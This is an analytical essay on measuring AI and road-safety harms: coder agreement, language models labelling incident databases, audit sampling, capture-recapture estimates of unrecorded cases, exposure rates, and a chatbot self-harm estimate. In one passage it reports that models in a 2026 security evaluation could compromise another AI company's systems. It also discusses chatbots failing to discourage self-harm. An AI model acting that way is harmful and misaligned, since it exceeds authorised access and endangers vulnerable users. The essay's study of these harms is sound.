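Two billing coders who follow the ICD-10-CM default will both record the shooting of a man walking down the street as an accident, so they will agree perfectly and both be wrong. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) makes the same point formally, stating that agreement with an annotator equals accuracy only if that annotator's labels count as the truth.

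Low agreement is more informative, since if two coders give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. It can also show which definitions need work. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) describes a tool that calculates alpha for each incident in tests of AIAAIC's taxonomy, so that the taxonomy's designers can find the cases and definitions people disagree about.

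Percent agreement can make coders look much more consistent on rare categories than they are. Suppose two coders each label two of 100 incidents as self-harm, with no incident in common. They agree on 96% of the incidents, but kappa is slightly below zero. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports a real example in which three language models labelled treatment advice. For one rare label, the models agreed on most answers because they nearly always said no, but kappa showed that they didn't agree on which answers deserved a yes.

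### Language models as coders

Language models now do much of this coding, and in some tests they agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. They still lagged in 2024, when *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* reported an average overlap of 0.71 between the tags three people gave to AI security incidents, but only about 0.55 between ChatGPT's tags and theirs.

By 2026, Mengesha and colleagues had found a kappa of 0.69 between their model and human raters on the autonomous vehicle question and 0.81 on the chatbot question. Both were 0.13 higher than the average kappa between pairs of people. Because there were so few raters, they called the test a sanity check rather than proof that the model was equivalent to a person. They also instructed the model to choose "indeterminate" over "false" in doubtful cases, which kept those cases visible as partial matches.

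Testing a model on the cases used to improve it can easily overstate its accuracy. In *The Quiet Path*, the model's labels first had a kappa of 0.76 with two researchers' agreed labels. The researchers refined the prompt, reran it on the same 100 incidents, and kappa rose to 0.97. Only a test on different incidents could show how well the new prompt works in general. Bajaj's keyword classifier has the same limitation. It matched 49 of 50 labels, but Bajaj developed the keywords from those 50 incidents and says the result measures consistency, not performance on new cases.

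Lambros and Wilson (2026) made the most thorough attempt to measure and correct a model's errors in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. Both belong to a working group at OWASP, a software security foundation that ranks the risks of language models. They had three language models sort 6,639 incidents, mostly software vulnerabilities but including 342 harms from AIAAIC, into 20 risk categories, then checked samples by hand and used the error rates to correct the counts.

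Positive predictive value ranged from 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, to 13% for weaknesses in the databases that some AI systems search, so a single accuracy figure could not correct both categories. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better, but each would still need its own check. Lambros and Wilson did not directly check positive predictive value on the AIAAIC incidents, so their correction for those incidents rests on an assumption.

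The study also reveals an error that no matrix can correct. About 38% of the hand-checked incidents belonged to none of the 20 categories, but the classifier used for the ranking assigned every incident to one. Its total for "none of these" would be zero whether the true number was 10 or 1,000, so the true number can't be estimated from that total.

The hand-checked labels were themselves uncertain. One reviewer labelled 1,200 incidents before seeing the models' votes, and those first labels differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time. After seeing the votes, the reviewer overruled the consensus on 553 incidents, or 46%, so the reviewer must have switched to the models' answer in about 350 cases. The votes may have exposed real mistakes, or they may have swayed a reviewer who was right the first time, and without a second reviewer there's no way to tell. Lambros and Wilson published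 both sets of labels, so others can check how much the choice between them matters.

### When the model changes

The MIT tracker has had much less checking. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains that the tool sends each incident to a language model twice, first to summarise it and classify the risk, then to rate the severity of each harm. The second step uses only a structured list of harms, because commentary in the news reports had led to misclassifications. Spot checks suggested that the severity ratings differed from a person's by one or two points on a five-level scale for about 20% of incidents, and by more for a few. A two-point difference can mean that a minor harm is rated as serious.

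That 20% applies to the model in use at the time. Mylius says the tool calls "the latest version of Claude Sonnet", so a new release could change the coder even if the taxonomy and instructions stay the same. The three models that labelled treatment advice had identical prompts but applied the labels at significantly different rates. A new version of one model might differ less from its predecessor than models from different companies differ from each other, but this would have to be tested.

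Switching to a better model can create a false trend, just as better death certificates can make deaths from falls appear to rise. If the old model detects 60 of every 100 incidents of serious psychological harm and the new one detects 90, the recorded number will jump in the year of the update even if the true number stays the same.

A software update can have the same effect as replacing every coder on a human team overnight, which seldom happens. But Mylius points out that a model can also reclassify a whole database, which would be very slow by hand. If the tracker's maintainers used one fixed version of the model to classify every incident, old and new, they would remove the jump between versions. They would still need to measure that version's errors, because the false rise in gun accidents happened without any change of coder.

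### A yearly audit

An audit needs enough true cases of each category that matters, and a large total sample doesn't guarantee that. The approximate 95% margin of error for a sensitivity of *p*, measured on *n* true cases, is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Estimating a sensitivity of 70% with a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires about 80 true cases, and a margin of five points requires about 320. If 5% of incidents involve self-harm, a random sample of 300 will contain around 15 such cases, giving a margin of 23 points. A small database may have to accept wide margins or combine several years of data, provided that its coders and rules haven't changed.

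Auditors can get better estimates by sampling rare codes more heavily. Suppose a model has labelled 100 of the AIID's 1,460 incidents as self-harm. Auditors check all 100, plus a random 200 of the other 1,360. They confirm 80 of the 100 and find four missed cases among the 200. Each of the 200 represents 6.8 incidents in the database, so the model probably missed about 27 cases, and its estimated sensitivity is 80 ÷ 107, or 75%. Because this estimate rests on only four missed cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 54% to 91%. If the auditors had checked only the 100 labelled incidents, they would have learned the positive predictive value, 80%, but nothing about missed cases.

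Two people should code each sampled incident from the original sources without seeing the existing label or each other's answers. A third person can then settle the disagreements, but the auditors should publish the agreement rate between the first two coders before any were settled. At 30 minutes per incident, the slowest rate that Pittaras and McGregor reported, two people would need 300 hours in total to code the 300 sampled incidents.

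This kind of audit checks whether a label matches the sources, which may be wrong. Snyder and colleagues note that someone who accidentally shot himself might tell the ambulance crew about a drive-by shooting. Similarly, a company might blame an AI system for an employee's mistake, and two careful coders would both repeat the error. For incidents that led to a court case or an official investigation, auditors should also compare the label with the court or investigation records.

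Alongside the yearly sample, the maintainers should keep a fixed reference set of perhaps 200 incidents with carefully settled labels. Whenever they change the model, prompt or coding manual, they run the old and new versions on this set before using the new one. Since the incidents are the same, any systematic difference comes from the change in coding. The maintainers should never use the set to improve a prompt, or it will have the same problem as the 100 incidents in *The Quiet Path*. They may also need to keep some of the labels private, because future models could learn published labels during training.

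New incidents gradually come to differ from those in a fixed set, so the set can't replace the fresh sample. Auditors should publish each year's matrix as counts, as Miller's team did, because percentages alone don't show whether an error rate came from 837 cases or 15. They should also publish the model version, the prompt and the default rules.

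## Estimating the cases nobody recorded

A yearly audit measures how well coders label the incidents in a database, but it can't detect incidents that were never recorded. To estimate those, researchers need information from outside the database, such as a survey or a second list of cases. Road safety researchers have used both for decades and have found that the missing cases differ from the recorded ones.

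### Crashes missing from police records

American police records leave out more than half of all crashes, but few serious injuries. Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023) estimated this underreporting in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, written for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. They graded each casualty by their worst injury on the six-point Abbreviated Injury Scale, a grade known as MAIS.

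| Outcome in 2019 | In police records | Missing | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with damage only | 4,390,169 | 6,503,550 | 59.7% |
| People with minor injuries (MAIS1) | 2,561,954 | 1,313,311 | 33.9% |
| People with moderate injuries (MAIS2) | 310,848 | 116,271 | 27.2% |
| People with serious injuries (MAIS3) | 132,222 | 8,945 | 6.3% |
| People with worse or fatal injuries | 62,972 | 0 | 0% |

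The zero in the last row is an assumption. Blincoe and colleagues believe that police hear about virtually all of these cases.

No single correction factor works for every level of injury severity. Across all injuries, the true number is about 1.47 times the police figure. Multiplying the police figure for serious injuries by 1.47 would give 194,000 people, but the estimate is 141,000. Comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers depend on accurate corrections.

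Police records also make crashes look more dangerous than they are. People who died or were seriously injured make up 6.4% of recorded casualties but only 4.5% of all casualties. AI incident databases that rely on news probably overrepresent dramatic cases even more, but nobody has produced a table like this one for AI harms.

Researchers can find crashes that the police don't know about by asking drivers. NHTSA's telephone surveys found an unreported share of 47% in 1981 and about 30% in a survey completed in 2010. The 2019 estimate was 53% for all crashes. According to *NHTSA*, an item in Traffic Safety Pulse News, that estimate drew on consumer surveys, in-car observation and other sources. Because the methods changed, the rise from 30% to 53% doesn't show that drivers became less likely to report crashes. Telephone surveys may also miss minor crashes because some people forget them before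 an interviewer calls.

The gap also depends on who was hurt. In *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads*, Swedler, Ali and colleagues (2024) compared NHTSA's police-based data with hospital data and found that nonfatal injuries were underreported by about 16% for pedestrians and 37% for cyclists. The study is mainly about children, but these figures seem to cover everyone in it, up to age 39. The researchers share the underlying comparison only on request.

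Correcting for these gaps changes how the two groups compare. For 2016 to 2020, the police data contain about 195,000 nonfatal pedestrian injuries and 147,000 nonfatal cyclist injuries in this age range. If the police missed 16% of the pedestrian injuries and 37% of the cyclist injuries, each true total was between 230,000 and 235,000. Cyclist injuries may therefore have been as common as pedestrian injuries, although the police data contain about a quarter fewer of them.

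A hospital case missing from police data wasn't necessarily unreported. About 71% of the cyclist crashes in the hospital data happened off the road, so they fall outside NHTSA's case definition. Unless these crashes are removed, a difference in definitions will look like a failure to report.

Reporting can vary between neighbourhoods too. Streetsblog's *Why U.S. Car Crash Reporting Is Broken* (2021) describes a study in Washington, D.C., where police failed to record up to 30% of emergency calls about drivers hitting pedestrians, cyclists and other road users. The gaps were most common in Black and brown neighbourhoods. If the city used only police records to choose which junctions to rebuild, it would overlook some of the dangerous ones in those neighbourhoods.

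### Six counts from one city

Herrera Ortiz, Pérez Ferrer and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in collisions and traffic mortality rates in Mexico City*, compared six sources that researchers and officials had been using interchangeably. The counts for 2022 were far apart:

| Source | How a case gets in | Collisions | Collisions with injury | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency centre | A call, alarm or camera alerts the centre, and an officer confirms the crash | 87,362 | 36,117 | No count |
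| AXA, a car insurer | A claims adjuster attends a crash involving an insured car | 58,879 | 7,489 | 10 |
| Prosecutors | They treat the crash as a crime | 8,747 | 3,924 | 728 |
| Police data | Police or a prosecutor investigate | 7,596 | 1,648 | 255 |
| Death certificates | The certificate gives a road crash as the cause | – | – | 603 |
| Forensic institute | It performs an autopsy | – | – | 1,053 |

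AXA recorded nearly eight times as many collisions as the police but only ten deaths. Its adjusters deal mostly with mild crashes, and they record a death only if it happens at the scene.

The police data also leave out people who die later, but that explains only part of the shortfall. Like the police, the emergency centre records only deaths at the scene, yet it had 713 fatal collisions against 245 in the police data. Most of that difference must therefore come from fatal crashes that never entered the police data.

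The forensic institute probably has the most complete count of deaths, since it examines everyone who dies by accident, by violence or in suspicious circumstances, but nobody knows the true total. Gaps like these are one reason the WHO makes its own estimates of road deaths.

The choice of source matters even more for trends. From 2015 to 2019, road deaths recorded on death certificates fell by 52%, from 764 to 368, while the forensic institute's count fell by only 5%, from 1,021 to 966. Herrera Ortiz and colleagues warn that the share of certificates with an ill-defined cause changes over time, so much of the fall may be artificial, as with Norway's deaths from falls. An official relying on certificates could have credited a safety campaign with halving road deaths.

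Between 2020 and 2022, recorded deaths rose by 3% on death certificates, 16% at the forensic institute and 70% in the police data. The police total was 17% of the institute's in 2020 and 24% in 2022. If the forensic figures are right, most of the police increase came from better recording.

### Estimating the total from two lists

None of the six sources is complete, but the overlap between two incomplete lists can help estimate how many cases are on neither. The method is called capture-recapture, after the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and check how many in a second catch have marks.

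Suppose the police in a city list 600 people injured in crashes, hospitals list 500, and 300 people are on both lists. The hospitals treated half of the people on the police list. If they also treated half of the injured people the police missed, their 500 patients are half of all the injured, and the total is about 1,000.

The Chapman formula adjusts this calculation slightly. The simple version tends to be too high when the overlap is small, and it fails altogether when there is no overlap. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ as the sizes of the two lists and *m* as the number of people on both, the formula is

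estimate = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1

For this city, the estimate is 601 × 501 ÷ 301 − 1, or about 999 people. The lists contain 800 different people (600 + 500 − 300), so about 199 people are missing from both.

The usual formula for the standard error is

√[(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)(*n*₁ − *m*)(*n*₂ − *m*) ÷ ((*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2))]

Here the standard error is about 26, so the 95% range is roughly 949 to 1,050. That range allows only for chance and doesn't get wider when one of the method's several assumptions is false.

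| Assumption | How it might fail | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both lists cover the same place, period and kinds of case | Hospitals include cyclists hurt off the road | Too high |
| Every entry is a real case | A hospital codes a fall as a crash | Too high |
| Clerks match people correctly | A misspelled name hides a match | Too high |
| Being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other | Police call ambulances to the crashes they attend | Too low |
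| On at least one list, every case has the same chance of inclusion | Both lists favour severe injuries | Too low |

Matching errors have a large effect on the estimate. If clerks missed 30 of the 300 matches, it would rise from 999 to 1,110, even though the number of people hurt was the same.

Some lists can't be matched at all. *The Barcelona Injury Surveillance System (BISS) for Safer Cities* (Pérez, Santamariña-Rubio and colleagues, 2026) reports that the city's emergency and hospital admission files lack a shared personal identifier. In 2024, the city recorded 123,420 emergency department episodes for injury and 18,749 admissions. Together, the files could cover anywhere from 123,420 separate episodes, if every admitted patient came through one of those emergency departments, to 142,169, if none did.

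When records have no names, researchers match them by time and place. Herrera Ortiz and colleagues treated two emergency records in Mexico City as duplicates if they had the same incident code and coordinates and were no more than an hour apart. This rule can merge two separate crashes at a busy junction, or miss a duplicate if two callers give slightly different locations.

Dependence between lists is harder to fix because it leaves no visible error. Researchers can reduce it by estimating mild and severe injuries separately, but only if both lists record severity, and Barcelona's police data don't. With three or more lists, statisticians can model the dependence between pairs, but they still have to make an assumption about any dependence that all the lists share.

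### The retracted Ethiopian estimate

In 2014, Abegaz and colleagues used capture-recapture on police and hospital records and concluded that road deaths and injuries were underreported in Ethiopia. *PLOS One* retracted the paper in January 2026. According to the editors' *Retraction* (2026), the capture-recapture formula gives different totals when applied to the matched and unmatched counts in the paper's tables.

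A statistical adviser and an independent member of the editorial board examined the problem. They considered whether the columns of unmatched cases had been mislabelled, but that would not have explained all the figures. The paper did not give its method for calculating standard errors and confidence intervals, and the journal could not obtain the underlying data. One of the five authors disagreed with the retraction. The others did not respond directly or could not be reached.

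The retraction doesn't show that Ethiopia's records are complete. It means that nobody should use these estimates to measure the gap.

Column labels matter in this calculation because *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the whole lists, including the matched cases. If an analyst used only the unmatched cases from the city example (300 from the police and 200 from the hospitals), the formula would give an estimate of 200 people, although the lists already contain 800. Anyone who publishes an estimate should give both list totals, the overlap and the rule for matching cases, so that readers can repeat the calculation.

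### Why the AIID and AIM can't be paired

The AIID and AIM break two of the assumptions for estimating the total number of AI incidents from a pair of lists, since their case definitions differ and AIM contains duplicate entries. Researchers could fix much of this by hand, but it is harder to correct for the fact that both databases get most of their incidents from the news.

Suppose 1,000 AI incidents happen in a year, and half of them are newsworthy. Each database includes a newsworthy incident with a probability of 0.8 and any other incident with a probability of 0.05. On average, each list contains

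500 × 0.8 + 500 × 0.05 = 425 incidents

and the number on both lists is

500 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 500 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 321

The Chapman formula then gives an estimate of about 562 incidents, a little over half the true number. The two lists contain 529 different incidents, so an analyst would conclude that only 33 were missing from both, when 471 were.

The result would also look precise, with a 95% range of about 547 to 577, because a large overlap produces a small standard error. The databases overlap so much only because they draw on the same news coverage.

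This error can occur even when the two databases are entirely independent within each group and nobody copies entries between them. It is enough that incidents with a good chance of appearing in one also have a good chance of appearing in the other.

Separating the newsworthy incidents from the rest would not help much. Each list has about 25 of the less newsworthy incidents, and only one or two would be on both. One match gives an estimate of 337 and two give 224, while the true number is 500. And if some harms have no chance of reaching the news, comparing news-based lists cannot reveal them.

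### Finding a more independent list

A better second list would include incidents for reasons unrelated to news coverage. It could be much smaller than AIM and still give a better estimate. The next table changes only the second list, keeping the same 1,000 incidents and news-based first list of 425.

| Second list | Share of newsworthy incidents | Share of others | Incidents on it | On both lists | Estimated total |
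|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another news-based database | 80% | 5% | 425 | 321 | 562 |
| A complaints register unaffected by news | 20% | 20% | 200 | 85 | 995 |
| Claims that insurers settled quietly | 10% | 40% | 250 | 50 | 2,096 |

The complaints register has fewer than half as many incidents as the second news-based database, but its estimate is almost exactly right. Its 95% range, from about 853 to 1,136, is wide and contains the true total.

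The insurance list causes the opposite error if companies settle some claims partly to keep them out of the news. The list is then not independent of news reports, even though journalists didn't compile it, so its overlap with them will be too small and the estimate too high.

Real lists will be less tidy than these. The main candidates each have a different weakness:

- Court files include harms that no newspaper covered, but journalists read lawsuits, and the AIID adds them to its entries. Cases that people can't afford to bring won't appear.
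- Insurers see claims that never become public. They know little about harms that no policy covers, such as a wrongful arrest.
- Complaints to regulators come directly from the people affected, who first have to realise that an AI system was involved. News coverage may also prompt people to complain.
- Company logs can reveal harms that users never noticed. Companies control access to them, however, and a log may show what a chatbot said without showing what happened to the user.

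Regulators' complaints or company logs look most promising for a first trial. Researchers should choose one kind of harm, one country and one year, then take a random sample of cases from the complaints or logs and look for each one in the AIID. If the sample represents that kind of harm fairly, the share they find there directly estimates the AIID's reporting probability. To match cases, they would need details including the date, place, product and company, which privacy rules may make difficult to get.

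Aviation has gone much further in combining sources. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that the Federal Aviation Administration's systems receive reports of 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. The paper adds that air traffic staff supplied 7% of reports and extra information for another 7%. Even a channel that supplies few reports can therefore fill gaps in existing records.

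A bird strike is easier to recognise than most AI harms, and airport staff can often find physical evidence of it. AI incident databases are unlikely to approach 91% coverage soon, but they could increase their coverage by drawing on several kinds of reporter, as bird strike reporting does.

### AI incidents in company filings

Listed companies must publish regular reports for investors, which might seem useful as a second list of incidents. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026, *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*) checked how many AIID incidents appear in those reports.

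They started with 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 and linked 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission over the next 12 months. Then they classified the most specific mention they found:

| Most specific mention in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
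| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The four identified incidents involved Zillow, General Motors (twice) and Meta. Two had large financial effects. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges from closing its algorithm-driven home-buying business, and General Motors reported $478 million from restructuring Cruise, its driverless-car business.

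The small numbers seem fairly reliable. Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents in the last two rows and found that their search had missed no specific mentions. The second row is less reliable because another coder disagreed with the classification of all three incidents. The researchers therefore treat seven as an upper bound on the number of incidents that investors could trace in some way.

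These results don't show that the companies broke the law. American securities law has a materiality threshold, which depends on whether a reasonable investor would likely consider a fact important. An AI system can seriously harm one person without affecting the value of a company the size of Alphabet, which accounted for 86 of the 307 incidents. Only two of the 42 incidents that the researchers rated severe were among the seven.

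Filings would make a poor second list for the same reason. They favour expensive incidents, which journalists also tend to cover, so the estimated total would probably be too low.

Also, the 1.3% is only the share of these AIID incidents that companies identified in filings. Capture-recapture requires the full size of both lists. To find out what share of the incidents in filings the AIID misses, someone would have to list every AI incident in the filings and then look for each one in the AIID.

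### When old incidents surface together

The reporting probability can change suddenly, sometimes for incidents that happened long before. Matias and Zhang (2026) describe one such change in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI researchers ran a security evaluation without enough safeguards to stop their models from compromising another AI company's systems. AI developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

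When disclosures cluster like this, some of the increase comes from people looking for a kind of incident they had not looked for before. Part of it may also reflect a real deterioration in AI safety, since the systems are becoming more capable.

Suppose a company has 20 such incidents every year, and its routine checks find two. In the fourth year, it searches its old logs and finds half of the 18 it missed each year. That adds nine incidents per year, or 36 in total, all disclosed in the fourth year.

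| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Recorded, by year of disclosure | 2 | 2 | 2 | 38 |
| Recorded, by year of event | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Recorded, by year of event, if logs survive for only two years | 2 | 2 | 11 | 11 |

Counting incidents by year of disclosure produces a nineteenfold rise. Counting them by year of event removes the rise, but only if the company kept its logs for all four years and searched them equally well. If the company deletes logs after two years, incidents still appear to increase more than fivefold between the second and third years.

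A new legal duty to report has a similar effect. If it raises the share of incidents that companies report from 10% to 60%, that alone will increase the count sixfold. Sorting by year of event doesn't solve this problem unless the duty also covers earlier incidents.

Analysts can check for a false surge by separately counting the incidents that came through channels open in every year. In the table, the count from the company's routine checks is flat, at two incidents a year. For this comparison, the database must record when each incident happened, when someone discovered it, when it became public and how it came to light. The comparison is less reliable if a new duty changes the older channels, for example if journalists begin to use the official reports.

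Late discovery also makes the most recent years look safer than they were. The AIID listed the Kansas police lieutenant's misuse of licence-plate cameras almost four years after a local station covered it. A 2023 count of 2022 incidents would have missed it. A fall in the latest year's count may disappear as editors add cases from that year. Databases should publish the date of each count and keep earlier versions for comparison.

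A reporting duty may also produce no surge in reports. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's RAISE Act, which covers the developers of the largest AI models, gives some of those involved an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports easier to file and setting strong standards for conflicts of interest. If few reports arrive after such a law takes effect, regulators would need to inspect a sample of company logs to find out whether incidents are rare or companies are not reporting them.

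## Turning counts into rates

Even a complete count of harmful events rises when people drive more or talk to chatbots more, so statisticians divide the count by a measure of exposure. The measure they choose can change the size of a trend and how countries rank.

### Road deaths per inhabitant, per vehicle and per kilometre

The International Transport Forum's *Road Safety Annual Report 2025* (2025) compares countries by three rates. One of them, deaths per inhabitant, measures an average person's risk of dying on the road. Nearly every country has the population figures needed to calculate it, and readers can compare it with the death rate from heart disease. The UN also uses this rate to monitor road deaths for its development goals, according to BITRE's *International road safety comparisons*. But a country where few people own cars can have a low rate even if its roads are dangerous.

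Deaths per kilometre driven measure the danger of the traffic itself. In theory this rate is the best guide to the safety of a road network, but the Forum could give it for only 22 countries, because few others measure distance driven. The rate also includes cyclists' deaths but not the kilometres they ride, so a country with many cyclists looks more dangerous than it is.

The number of registered vehicles is a substitute for distance travelled, but some countries leave scrapped vehicles on the register. If a country has 120 deaths and a million working vehicles, its rate is 1.2 deaths per 10,000 vehicles. If the register also includes 200,000 scrapped vehicles, the rate drops to 1.0.

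Czechia and the United States change places when the denominator changes:

| 2024 | Czechia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Road deaths | 494 | 39,345 |
| Deaths per 100,000 inhabitants | 4.5 | 11.6 |
| Deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| Vehicle-kilometres per inhabitant | about 5,800 | about 15,700 |

The American figure of 7.4 is converted from the 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles that NHTSA reported for 2024. The Forum's chart shows both countries at 7.8, but its American figure is for 2023. Czechia's rate that year was 8.3, according to the International Transport Forum's *Road Safety Annual Report 2024* (2024), so Czechia had the higher rate in both years.

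The last row of the table explains the reversal, because the two rates are linked:

deaths per inhabitant = deaths per kilometre × kilometres per inhabitant

Driving was slightly more deadly per kilometre in Czechia than in the United States, but Americans were 2.6 times as likely as Czechs to die on the road because they drove 2.7 times as far per person.

Both rates are correct, and people who want different policies prefer different ones. Zipper (2026), in *US Roads Look a Lot Safer If You Use This Metric*, stresses that the American rate per inhabitant is more than twice that of several similar countries. SSTI's *Roads less traveled* (2026) quotes his comparison of deaths per mile to cancer deaths per cigarette smoked. A government could lower deaths per cigarette by making cigarettes less harmful, but not by persuading people to quit. But an engineer comparing two road designs needs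 the rate per kilometre, since the better design may also attract more traffic.

The choice matters less for most countries. Australia's National Road Safety Data Hub describes the three rates as highly correlated, and Norway had the lowest rate on all three measures in 2024. But trends can differ considerably. The International Transport Forum reports that in Czechia, between 2012 and 2022, deaths per inhabitant fell by 29%, deaths per kilometre by 43% and deaths per vehicle by 46%.

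### When headlines confuse the rate with the number

In July 2026 the WHO released figures on road deaths from 2011 to 2025. The death rate fell by 21% and the number of deaths by 9%, as Global NCAP's *WHO reports road safety progress as global leaders adopt new Declaration* reported. These figures are consistent if the world's population grew by about 15%, since 0.91 ÷ 0.79 is about 1.15.

WHO's release, *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026), caused confusion. One version of the text applied the 21% to deaths, as the headline does, while another, under the same headline, applies it to the "global rate". *Road deaths have declined globally since 1990 except in poorer countries* (Stobbe, 2026) and *Global road deaths fall 21%, but South-East Asia sees just 2% decline* (Paul, 2026) both reported a 21% fall in deaths. *WHO new data*, from the road safety charity iRAP, did the same at first,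 but iRAP later changed it to give 9% for deaths and 21% for the rate.

About 1.16 million people died on the roads in 2025. If that was 9% fewer than in 2011, the yearly toll fell by about 115,000. A 21% fall would have been about 310,000, so the mistaken headlines made the progress look nearly three times as large. The error also affects how people judge the UN's target of halving the number of deaths between 2021 and 2030, because a growing country could halve its death rate and still miss the target.

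Stobbe's headline relies on a similar unsupported inference about the years since 1990. The study behind it found that the death rate fell by more than 30% by 2023. The world's population grew by about half in that time, so a simple rate per inhabitant would have to fall by about a third before the number of deaths fell.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Traffic engineers can count cars on a road, but nobody outside the AI companies can count conversations. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate them for one kind of harm. They began with a question in a fixed format, which they call SORT after its four parts:

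| Part | What it defines | The question about self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | What exposes them to the harm | The user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages these thoughts or acts, or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | The period | Calendar years 2024 and 2025 |

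The subject and opportunity define the denominator, and the risk event defines the numerator. Every harmful conversation is therefore also counted in the denominator, which avoids the mismatch that cyclists cause in road statistics.

No direct count of such conversations was found, so the estimate combines partial sources. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, of whom about 18% were in the United States. The estimate scales the figures up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots, which fell from about 75% to about 60% over the two years.

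The researchers then needed the share of users who talk about suicide. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that percentage to every company and every month.

To estimate the harm, they used OpenAI's tests of how its models reply in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. They estimated that 60% of replies were "undesired" until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The table shows the calculation for one week at each end of the period. The last two rows apply the researchers' percentages to their estimates of the number of users.

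| One week in | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US users of all chatbots | 34 million | 243 million |
| Relevant conversations (0.15%) | 51,000 | 365,000 |
| Share with undesired replies | 60% | 8% |
| Harmful conversations | 31,000 | 29,000 |

Adding up the months produced the totals mentioned earlier: 2.4 million harmful conversations out of 4 million in 2024, and 4 million out of 12 million in 2025. The rate in the second year, as a fraction of the rate in the first, was

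(4 ÷ 12) ÷ (2.4 ÷ 4) = 0.33 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.56

Harm per conversation therefore fell by about 44%. (The paper prints its version of this fraction upside down, as 3/1.7, but gives roughly the right answer.)

As with Czechia and the United States, using a different denominator reverses the result. Per 1,000 US residents, harmful conversations rose from about 7 to about 12. The rate per conversation better shows whether companies made their chatbots safer, while the rate per resident is more useful to a health department planning crisis services.

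The yearly totals also don't show a turning point. If use grew steadily during 2025, there were about 145,000 harmful conversations a week in July, just before the replies improved. By December, the weekly number was slightly lower than at the start of 2024, although seven times as many people were using chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and reversal within one period, but monthly figures would have shown it.

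### How likely is it that the rate fell?

The method sorts each result into one of four trajectories, or calls it unclassifiable. The probabilities for the self-harm question were:

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | 58.6% |
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | 9.8% |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | 0% |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | 0% |
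| Unclassifiable | Direction of one or both too uncertain | | 31.6% |

To get these figures, the researchers judged that each yearly harm figure had a 95% chance of being within a factor of two of the truth, and each exposure figure within a factor of 1.5. They then used a computer to draw many random values from those ranges and checked the direction of the trends in each draw.

Under the stated assumptions, the rate per conversation falls in about 82% of draws, rises in about 14%, and is nearly flat in the rest. The method is deliberately cautious. It subtracts the 14% from the 82% and treats only the difference, about 68%, as classifiable, which leaves nearly a third of the probability "unclassifiable". The 58.6% is therefore not the chance that chatbots became safer per conversation.

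The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated harm as a share of exposure. As a result, about one draw in ten has more harmful conversations in 2024 than relevant conversations of any kind, which is impossible. It would be better to draw the number of conversations and the share of undesired replies, then multiply them.

That change would also show that the uncertainty in the rate lies in OpenAI's scores for its own models, which account for the entire fall from 60% to 33%. If the true share of users who discuss suicide were 0.3% rather than 0.15%, the number of harmful conversations and the total would both double, and the rate would stay the same.

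### One company's figures

Applying OpenAI's scores to every chatbot affects the size of the estimated fall more than its direction. ChatGPT accounted for roughly two thirds of the estimated conversations in 2025. If the other chatbots also gave undesired replies 60% of the time in 2024 but didn't improve, the overall share for 2025 would be two thirds of 33% plus one third of 60%, or 42%, and the rate would have fallen by 30% instead of 44%. Even if the other chatbots had given undesired replies in every relevant conversation in 2025, the overall share would have been 56%, still below 60%. The trend could reverse only if those chatbots had been much safer than ChatGPT in 2024 and had then become much worse.

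A more serious doubt concerns the quality of OpenAI's measure. The company decided which replies counted as undesired and tested its models on conversations chosen for their difficulty. Most real conversations are probably easier, so the estimate of 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 may be far too high. A new model might also improve more on the test than with real users. If the improvement with real users was half as large, harm per conversation fell by 22%. An outside team could check this by scoring a random sample of real conversations from before and after each model change.

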